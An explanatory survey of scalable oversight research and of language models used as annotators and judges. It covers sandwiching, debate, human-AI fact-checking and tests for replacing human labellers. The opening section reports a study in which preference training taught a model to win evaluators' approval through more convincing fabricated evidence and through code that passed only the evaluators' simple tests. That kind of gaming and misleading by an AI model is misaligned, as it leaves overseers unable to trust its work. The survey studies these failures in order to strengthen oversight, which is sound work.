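Graders can catch a mistake only if they have the knowledge and time to see it. Many people who compare a chatbot's answers lack one or the other, so they may prefer a wrong answer if it is easier to believe than to check. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on their choices would then make it more convincing without making it more accurate. As models take on work that few people can check, specialists could face the same problem. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight.

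### Training that makes errors harder to see

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect by having people judge a small language model's work from before and after preference training (the "RLHF" of the title). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model's answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. People without a time limit had supplied the right answers to the questions and an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

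| What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments like those that convinced earlier judges | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers like those that Chatbot Arena voters preferred | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs that passed the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

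The model's actual accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The untrained model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its inventions were more plausible and its arguments more consistent. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which were few and simple. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

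The programming result is less surprising than the other two because Wen and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that evaluators relied on simple tests, and designed the reward to imitate this. When they rewarded real correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often. The evaluators could also all read English or Python, so they mainly lacked time. More time might not help evaluators who lack the knowledge to judge the work.

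### Sandwiching

To find out whether a method helps people who lack knowledge, researchers need someone else who can tell whether it worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe it roughly as follows:

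1. Researchers choose a task on which the model has more of the necessary knowledge than the non-experts, but does worse than experts.
2. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may use any method except help from experts, including anything experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
4. Experts examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision.
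5. If the result falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

In Cotra's example, a group with no clinicians would try, without consulting a medical textbook, to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Clinicians would then review the advice. The long-term aim is a method that works the first time, so that people can use it where no expert is available to review the results.

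The design needs a clear difference in knowledge between the experts and the non-experts. If some of the non-experts already know the answers, a good result may reflect their knowledge instead of the method. If the experts make as many mistakes as the model, their review can't establish whether the non-experts succeeded. Researchers therefore need a measured gap between the two groups on the same questions, like the one between GPQA's specialists and its outsiders.

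### The first test

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest possible method, letting people chat with the model. They used four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and four-option questions about short stories from QuALITY. People had five minutes to answer the story questions, though reading the story would take 15 to 30.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
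| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The study used existing answer keys instead of experts, and the 90% figure is a guess at how well a committee of specialists would score. On QuALITY, the "experts" are people who had time to finish the story. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody supervising a model on unsolved problems could do.

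The experiment did not clearly separate experts from non-experts. Five people worked on each of the two tasks, and on each task one participant scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%), beating the model. Bowman and colleagues left these two participants out of the results. That was reasonable because the two didn't need the model's knowledge, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

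People working with the model did better than either the model alone or people alone, but this doesn't prove that they could tell when it was wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The researchers suggest that people did better with the model simply because they answered the questions they knew and accepted its answers on the rest.

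A rough calculation gives the accuracy to expect from that strategy. If people who score 57.2% alone either know the answer or guess among four options, they know about 43% of the answers. When simply asked, the model was also right 57.2% of the time. If it is equally accurate on the questions people don't know, accepting its answers to those questions would give 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76, close to the 75.4% that people achieved with the model. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, less than the 76.8% achieved, perhaps because participants could search the story to check the model's claims. The strategy will help less as models improve, because people will know fewer things that the model doesn't.

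### Critiques and debate

Researchers can have a model write a critique that lists an answer's faults, so that judges don't have to find them unaided. A programmer told that line 12 fails when a list is empty can check that claim without searching the whole program. But a model can also invent faults, and a judge who can't assess the answer may not be able to assess the criticism either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which a model called CriticGPT outperformed individual people at this kind of checking. People working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

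In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, attack each other's claims, and try to persuade a judge who knows less than they do. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, the best way to win is to argue honestly, so training models to win debates should make them more truthful.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%. This is a deliberately harsh comparison, since most chatbots are right more than half the time.

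### Two experiments with hidden stories

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) both used difficult questions about science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. In each debate, one side argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

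| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo arguing | 78% | 88% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, judges who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right. The researchers expected people who could read the story to get at least 89%.

Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. The human debates were more accurate than the consultancies and about a third shorter. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have exposed them, which an opponent in a debate could quote.

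GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted little, and about a third of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at lying, and judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Khan and colleagues got better arguments by generating 16 drafts at a time and choosing the most persuasive. When they used models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

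Judges can be usually right and still too confident. Michael and colleagues scored theirs with

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who answers "50%" immediately scores −1, while one who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 or less. Human debate averaged −0.89, but the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. In those, the judges would have scored better by ignoring the arguments.

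Both experiments created the gap between expert and non-expert by hiding the story from the judges. This makes the gap very clear, because judges can't know what happens in an obscure story they haven't read, and careful readers had agreed on the answers beforehand. But this kind of ignorance is unusual, because a judge can understand the right quotation as well as anyone once a debater produces it, whereas a layperson who reads a sentence from a cardiology paper may still not know what it implies.

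The checked quotations were also essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. They expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

### Experiments without a hidden text

In later experiments, the judges' ignorance of the topic was real. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judges were members of the public, and about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before,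 48.8% after).

The improvement was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. On questions with two options, a group that starts at 41% will tend to rise towards 50% even if everyone guesses at random the second time. Judging from the percentages, there were about 90 judges, and with so few, random guessing could also produce 57.6%. Carro and colleagues got better results when they combined several judges' answers in a vote that gave confident judges more weight. Accuracy then rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having judges discuss a debate among themselves added nothing.

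*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate also helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than consultancy did. The benefit was greater for people who already accepted the scientific consensus than for those who did not.

Recchia and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation, in which people know that a model is usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were 55% accurate before talking to it and 71% accurate afterwards, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its answer. Showing them arguments for both options first, much like a one-round debate, made no significant difference overall. It did help when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers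 hadn't planned that comparison.

More time and internet access didn't solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. The answers were again 75% correct, and the freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each one, or roughly 16 hours per person. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions got 73% right, and those without got 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. Researching the answers also made both groups more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

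Truth may have no advantage in argument when the listener knows little about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if the listener had low confidence. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. Each person talked with a single model, so nobody was there to expose the falsehoods, but this is similar to how most people use a chatbot.

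### When the model is usually ahead

People can still contribute if they work on the cases where the model is weakest. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues studied how well an AI checker and members of the public fact-checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Members of the public judged 75.1% correctly individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

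The AI checker judged each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, it was 60.5% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the public's majority vote. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but misled people when it was wrong. A one-round debate between two such outputs didn't help. The only method that worked was showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict. This raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, without measurably lowering it on the others. With this help and majority voting, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

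Once the raters had more practice, they were 82.7% accurate alone, and the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Aid designed for beginners may therefore need to change as they become more skilled.

People who review only low-confidence cases miss the mistakes a model makes confidently, as the results on TikTok comments suggested. The reported accuracies imply that about 125 of the roughly 170 errors left in the best system were confident mistakes.

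### What can serve as the check

All these experiments depended on someone already knowing the answers. If a model is more accurate than the available specialists, the fourth step of sandwiching stops working, because a disagreement might be the specialist's mistake. The best models' scores on GPQA's Diamond questions suggest that models are already more accurate than specialists on some multiple-choice science questions.

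Researchers can still restrict what people see or how long they have, as in the story experiments, and keep the right answers for scoring. This tests whether a method can get the truth from a better-informed debater, but not whether people can follow an argument that is beyond them. Researchers could also usefully repeat the test with increasingly strong models while experts can still check the results. If judges' accuracy rises with the debaters' skill, as Khan and colleagues found with model judges, there is some reason to trust the method a little beyond what experts can check, but there is no such reason if accuracy falls, as it did with consultancy.

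Some work can be checked without an expert who knows the answer. Tests can find errors in a program, a simulation can test an engineering design, and a biopsy can contradict a diagnosis. The check has to be broader than what the model learned to satisfy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the full set of tests revealed errors in programs written by a model that had learned to pass the two simplest tests. Waiting for real outcomes works for forecasts and some treatments, but it is slow.

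Where no such check exists, researchers could insert known errors into good work and measure how many the judges find with a particular aid. The inserted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes, so a high score would be only weak evidence that the judges can catch a model's errors, though a low score would be a clear warning that they can't.

Checking a model's answers for contradictions is less dependable. In 72 conversations in Recchia and colleagues' first study, people reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. But preference training made Wen and colleagues' model more consistent when it was wrong, and a model that has learned a false claim as true may never contradict itself.

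Jain and colleagues note that people are right by definition about their own preferences, however capable models become. A patient can say whether avoiding nausea matters more to them than recovering faster, but needs another source to learn whether the drug causes nausea.

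## Language models in the roles of annotator and judge

Developers now use language models to label comments, apply rubrics and check facts, work that people did a few years ago. A model that can replace a crowd worker can't necessarily replace an expert, so a claim that models match "humans" means little unless we know which humans and which task.

### Models and crowd workers in 2023

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli made an early case for replacing crowd workers with a language model. They had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers classify tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by stance on an issue, and compared the results with labels from trained annotators. ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third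 of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

Sorting tweets this way mainly requires applying a written definition carefully. The study therefore showed that a model could do crowd-level work, but it didn't test specialist knowledge.

In the same year, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West found that some crowd workers were already using language models. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes, and ran a detector of machine-written text on the summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, so the share may be lower for tasks that need only a click. Even so, researchers who have since compared a model with an online crowd may partly have been comparing it with other models.

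### Crowd-level and expert-level work

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 models on 20 datasets that already had human judgements. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation with people's ratings on a scale, at 0.50. Its correlations ranged from 0.82 for steps of mathematical reasoning to 0.17 for a set of Chinese-to-English translations.

Every model's ratings correlated more closely with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert averages also cover different datasets, so the experts may have rated harder material. On a set of conversations that both experts and crowd workers had rated for safety, GPT-4o agreed about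 equally poorly with both groups, with kappas of −0.20 and −0.22.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 200 items from each of five specialist datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, giving them the guidelines that human experts had followed. With plain instructions, the best model matched the experts' agreed labels on 68.7% of items. Its accuracy ranged from 47% when labelling the function of passages in court decisions to 86.5% on contracts. Asking models to reason step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy.

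Accuracy rose when three models discussed their answers. Unlike models in a debate, they could change their answers freely. Their agreement also became almost perfect, but this is weak evidence that they were right. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer even when another model had the correct one.

Tseng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they didn't score any individual expert against the agreed labels. Without that comparison, 68.7% doesn't show how far the models fell short of an individual expert, and testing newer models wouldn't fix this. Individual experts can also fall well short of the agreed labels, as the retina specialists did when scored against their own panel.

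*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) measured the experts' agreement as well as the models'. Three experts, three models and a crowd rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter had given unsolicited advice. The study calculated agreement with a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

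| Who agreed | Median kappa over the 21 questions | How closely the pattern across questions followed the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median rating | 0.60 | Correlation of 0.67 |
| The crowd with the experts' median rating | Lower on the whole | Correlation of 0.17 |

The model did much better than the crowd, but its apparent tie with the experts came from a comparison that slightly favored it. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts, but compared each expert with a single colleague, whose ratings are noisier than a median. The experts and the model both did best on questions with visible evidence, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The experts often disagreed on whether a reply showed an understanding of someone's feelings (0.29), so high agreement with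 any one of them wouldn't have meant much.

### Translation, where people also disagree

When professional translators mark errors in good translations, each marks fewer than half of the errors that another translator marks, which makes them an unreliable standard for judging a model. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared four models with people on several collections of translations, one covering 70 language pairs. On one collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly more than people agreed with one another in eight of 44 combinations of language pair and text type, and significantly less in 20. Agreement was mostly too low to support even tentative conclusions by the usual rule of thumb, whether people or models marked the errors.

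The models were weak mainly at marking minor errors. On major errors, Gemini's marks overlapped with people's almost as much as people's marks overlapped with each other's (0.43 against 0.45, where 1 is perfect overlap). On minor errors the gap was much wider, at 0.17 against 0.33. As translation systems improve, minor errors make up more of the difference between them, so this weakness will matter more.

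The models' worst failure was in scoring translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions said to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero. People did so and agreed almost perfectly. The models gave these translations high scores because they were accurate in other respects. Anyone who knew what Egyptian Arabic looks like could catch the mistake, even without a degree in translation.

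For Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human marking barely agreed with each other, and Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using such gaps to find faulty human work. A gap seems useful as a warning, but it doesn't show which round is faulty. A model would also agree unusually well with annotators who had secretly used a model.

### The alternative annotator test

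An accuracy score alone can't settle whether a model should replace people, because people don't score 100% either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with each person in turn:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples, and so does the model.
2. Leave one person out. For each example, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the person left out.
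3. Set d to 1 if the person matched the others better, −1 if the model did, and 0 if they tied.
4. Choose an allowance, ε, for the fact that people cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. Test whether the person's average lead is reliably smaller than the allowance, using

   t = (average d − ε) / (s / √n),

   where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of examples. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the model.
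6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For instance, Anna, Ben and Carla each decide whether 100 comments are hostile. Anna, Ben and the model label one comment "hostile", and Carla labels it "not hostile". When Carla is left out, the model matches both of the others and Carla matches neither, so the model does better. When Anna is left out, she and the model each match Ben but not Carla, so they tie.

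Suppose all three people agree on 70 comments, and the model contradicts them on eight of these. On the other 30, one person disagrees with the other two, and the model sides with the majority 23 times. The comparisons could then come out like this:

| Person left out | Model matched the others better | Tie | Person matched the others better | Average d | p-value with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
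| Anna | 3 | 89 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Ben | 8 | 84 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.007 |
| Carla | 12 | 80 | 8 | −0.04 | 0.001 |

After the correction, the model beats Ben and Carla but not Anna, and two out of three is enough to pass. It would have beaten none of them with no allowance, and all three with the allowance for experts. Because the allowance decides the result here, researchers should choose it before they see the labels. The suggested allowance is also largest when the annotators are experts, which makes sense financially but is risky if a mistake would be serious.

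On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one model from 2024 passed with at least one prompting method. Results often varied within a dataset. When describing skin lesions, for example, models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer may therefore be able to replace people on some questions in a task but not others.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model is right, because Calderon and colleagues proved that the ideal model for this test predicts the majority's answer. A biologist who correctly rejected the domestic ferrets in ImageNet would fail the test against workers who all accepted them. If an expert is available, a variant of the test measures how well the model and the non-experts each match that expert. A developer can still rig this variant by choosing poor non-experts, so anyone reporting the result should say who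 they were.

### What low human agreement does to the test

Even an excellent model may fail when people disagree a lot. Suppose a flawless model and three people answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the people make independent mistakes. If each person is right 90% of the time, the model agrees with the other two more often than each person does, by an average of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7. If each is right only 60% of the time, the lead is still 8 points, because the other two are now often wrong, but the standard error rises to 4.5. With no allowance, the model would usually pass in the first case and usually fail in the second.

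A large allowance creates the opposite problem. If the three people and the model all choose labels by coin toss, the model will nearly always pass with an allowance of 0.2. It is no worse than the people, but nobody should use the labels. Calderon and colleagues advise always reporting how much the people agreed. If agreement is low, they recommend an allowance below 0.1 and more examples.

### A version for changing groups of annotators

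The test needs the same people to label every example, which is often impractical with crowd workers who do a few items and leave. In November 2026, a group that included all three of its inventors published a version without this requirement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, compare whole panels of annotators instead of individuals:

1. Draw a random sample of examples, allowing repeats, and pick three human labels for each.
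2. Make a copy in which the model's label replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate the agreement in both versions, corrected for chance.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, replacing a person lowers agreement by less than the allowance.

The allowance is a tenth of the human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04, so agreement with the model on the panel has to stay above 0.56.

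When human agreement is very low, this allowance becomes too large. Three labels form three pairs, and replacing one label with a random guess leaves only one pair of human labels, so average agreement falls to about a third of its original value. If human agreement was 0.30, the loss is 0.20, which exceeds the allowance of 0.07. If it was 0.10, the loss is under 0.07 and the allowance is 0.09, so a random guesser could pass the test. Omar and colleagues saw this in simulations and recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2.

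The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when told to reason step by step, and in 95 when counting the best of up to five ways of prompting each model. All the models tested on a set of restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a set of texts about loneliness. People agreed very well on those texts (0.90), while the best panel that included a model reached only 0.61.

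One picture dataset also had reference labels, so the researchers could check whether the models that passed the test were accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average annotator, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring for pictures of everyday objects, but less so for subjects on which most annotators make the same mistake.

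The test can also favour a majority group. In a simulation with two groups of annotators with different views, a model that followed the larger group usually passed. Omar and colleagues suggest testing separately within each group when the groups are known. In the Chicago study, that would have meant separate tests against the community members and the graduate students, with more people in each group.

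### Judging research proposals

Deciding which research is worth doing has no answer key and takes experience. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the experts were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

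Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't help overall, as agreement was 49% afterwards, but it did help when the researchers ended up strongly confident, with agreement reaching 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. Because these are clear-cut cases, the estimate doesn't show how often researchers agree in general.

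The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. The other models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. If all 19 had guessed at random, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one reached 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning in two versions of the test, from 48% to 60% and from 46% to 58%, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

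Models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, didn't beat it. The lowest score was about 41%, which is within the range of about 40% to 60% that guessing can produce on 92 pairs, so it doesn't show a reliable tendency to prefer the worse proposal. If general ability were enough to predict these researchers' preferences, more of the models should have beaten chance.

The models may also be right on some of the pairs where they disagree with the researchers, because nobody carried out the proposed research. Each researcher had about six minutes per proposal to give an individual score. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubts that this kind of set-up gives anyone the resources to form a considered opinion.

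Models have done much better when scored on experimental results than on agreement with experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt at each task with less than half as much computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The two results are compatible, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. Together they suggest that low agreement with experts is poor evidence of low ability when the experts barely agree with one another.

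### Biases of language-model judges

Models often judge two answers differently depending on the order in which they see them, a mistake unrelated to subject knowledge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the answers. Three years later, swapping two research proposals still changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

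The usual remedy is to show both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of coming first but doesn't improve the judgement. In Baig and colleagues' test, the models most affected by order still tended to be the least accurate after averaging.

Length can also mislead a judge. The same 2023 paper reports a test in which answers were padded by rewording the items in a list and adding them again. GPT-4 preferred the padded version about 9% of the time, but two weaker models did so more than 90% of the time. Stronger models are evidently harder to fool this way, though a developer can easily repeat the test on any new judge.

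A model judge may also reward an answer for following the request too literally. The safety researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a prompt.

There is also evidence that models favour text like their own. All the models in Bavaresco and colleagues' study agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which fits such a bias but could also reflect differences between the datasets. A fairer test would have people and several models grade the same answers without knowing who wrote them, then check whether each model gives its own answers higher grades than the people do.

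### When models check the data that test models

These biases become hard to detect if a language model also supplies the reference standard. Suppose a judge labels a test of yes-or-no questions and gets 10% of them wrong. A developer then uses the test to compare three models, one of which comes from the judge's own family and shares most of its mistakes:

| Model | Really right | Score on the judge's labels |
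|---|---|---|
| A flawless model | 100% | 90% |
| An unrelated model | 95% | 86% |
| A model from the judge's family | 90% | 96% |

The ranking is almost exactly backwards. The example assumes that the related model shares eight of the judge's ten mistakes in every 100 questions, and that the unrelated model's mistakes are independent of the judge's. Having people review only the questions on which the judge and the related model disagree wouldn't help much, because they would see 4% of the questions and none of the 8% that both models got wrong.

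Bavaresco and colleagues point out that people and models can also agree because they share a bias, so even a human check may miss some errors. The problem is worse if the annotators paste the questions into a chatbot. A replacement test would then show close agreement between the model and human judgement, even though it had mostly compared the model with itself.

### What people still do

A developer who wants a model to do most of the labelling still needs people at several points:

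1. Someone who knows the subject writes the definitions and decides which mistakes matter most.
2. Several people of the kind the model is meant to replace label about 100 random examples without help from a model.
3. The developer tests the model on those examples, separately for each question it will have to answer.
4. The model labels the rest. People relabel a random sample and any topics on which the model did badly, much as a system that routes questions between cheap and expensive annotators would.
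5. People with the relevant knowledge label the final test set independently.

A model that fails the replacement test can still be useful for estimating an average. Calderon and colleagues mention statistical methods that correct for a model's errors. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 comments hostile. In a random sample of 500 of them, it labels 31% hostile and people label 24% hostile. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 23%. If the model and the people disagreed on 12% of the sample, the margin of error is about 3 points, compared with nearly 4 for the 500 human labels alone. This modest gain grows as the model makes fewer mistakes. The method doesn't correct the labels of individual comments.

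People can also start from a model's annotations instead of from scratch. Almaghout and colleagues cite one study in which translators marked 1.6 errors per segment with a model's suggestions and 0.5 without them, and another in which revising a model's marks took up to 12% less time. The extra marks may be errors people would otherwise have missed, but some may be suggestions they accepted too readily. Revised labels are probably fine for training or finding faults. For a test set used to compare models, it is safer to have at least some people work without seeing the suggestions.
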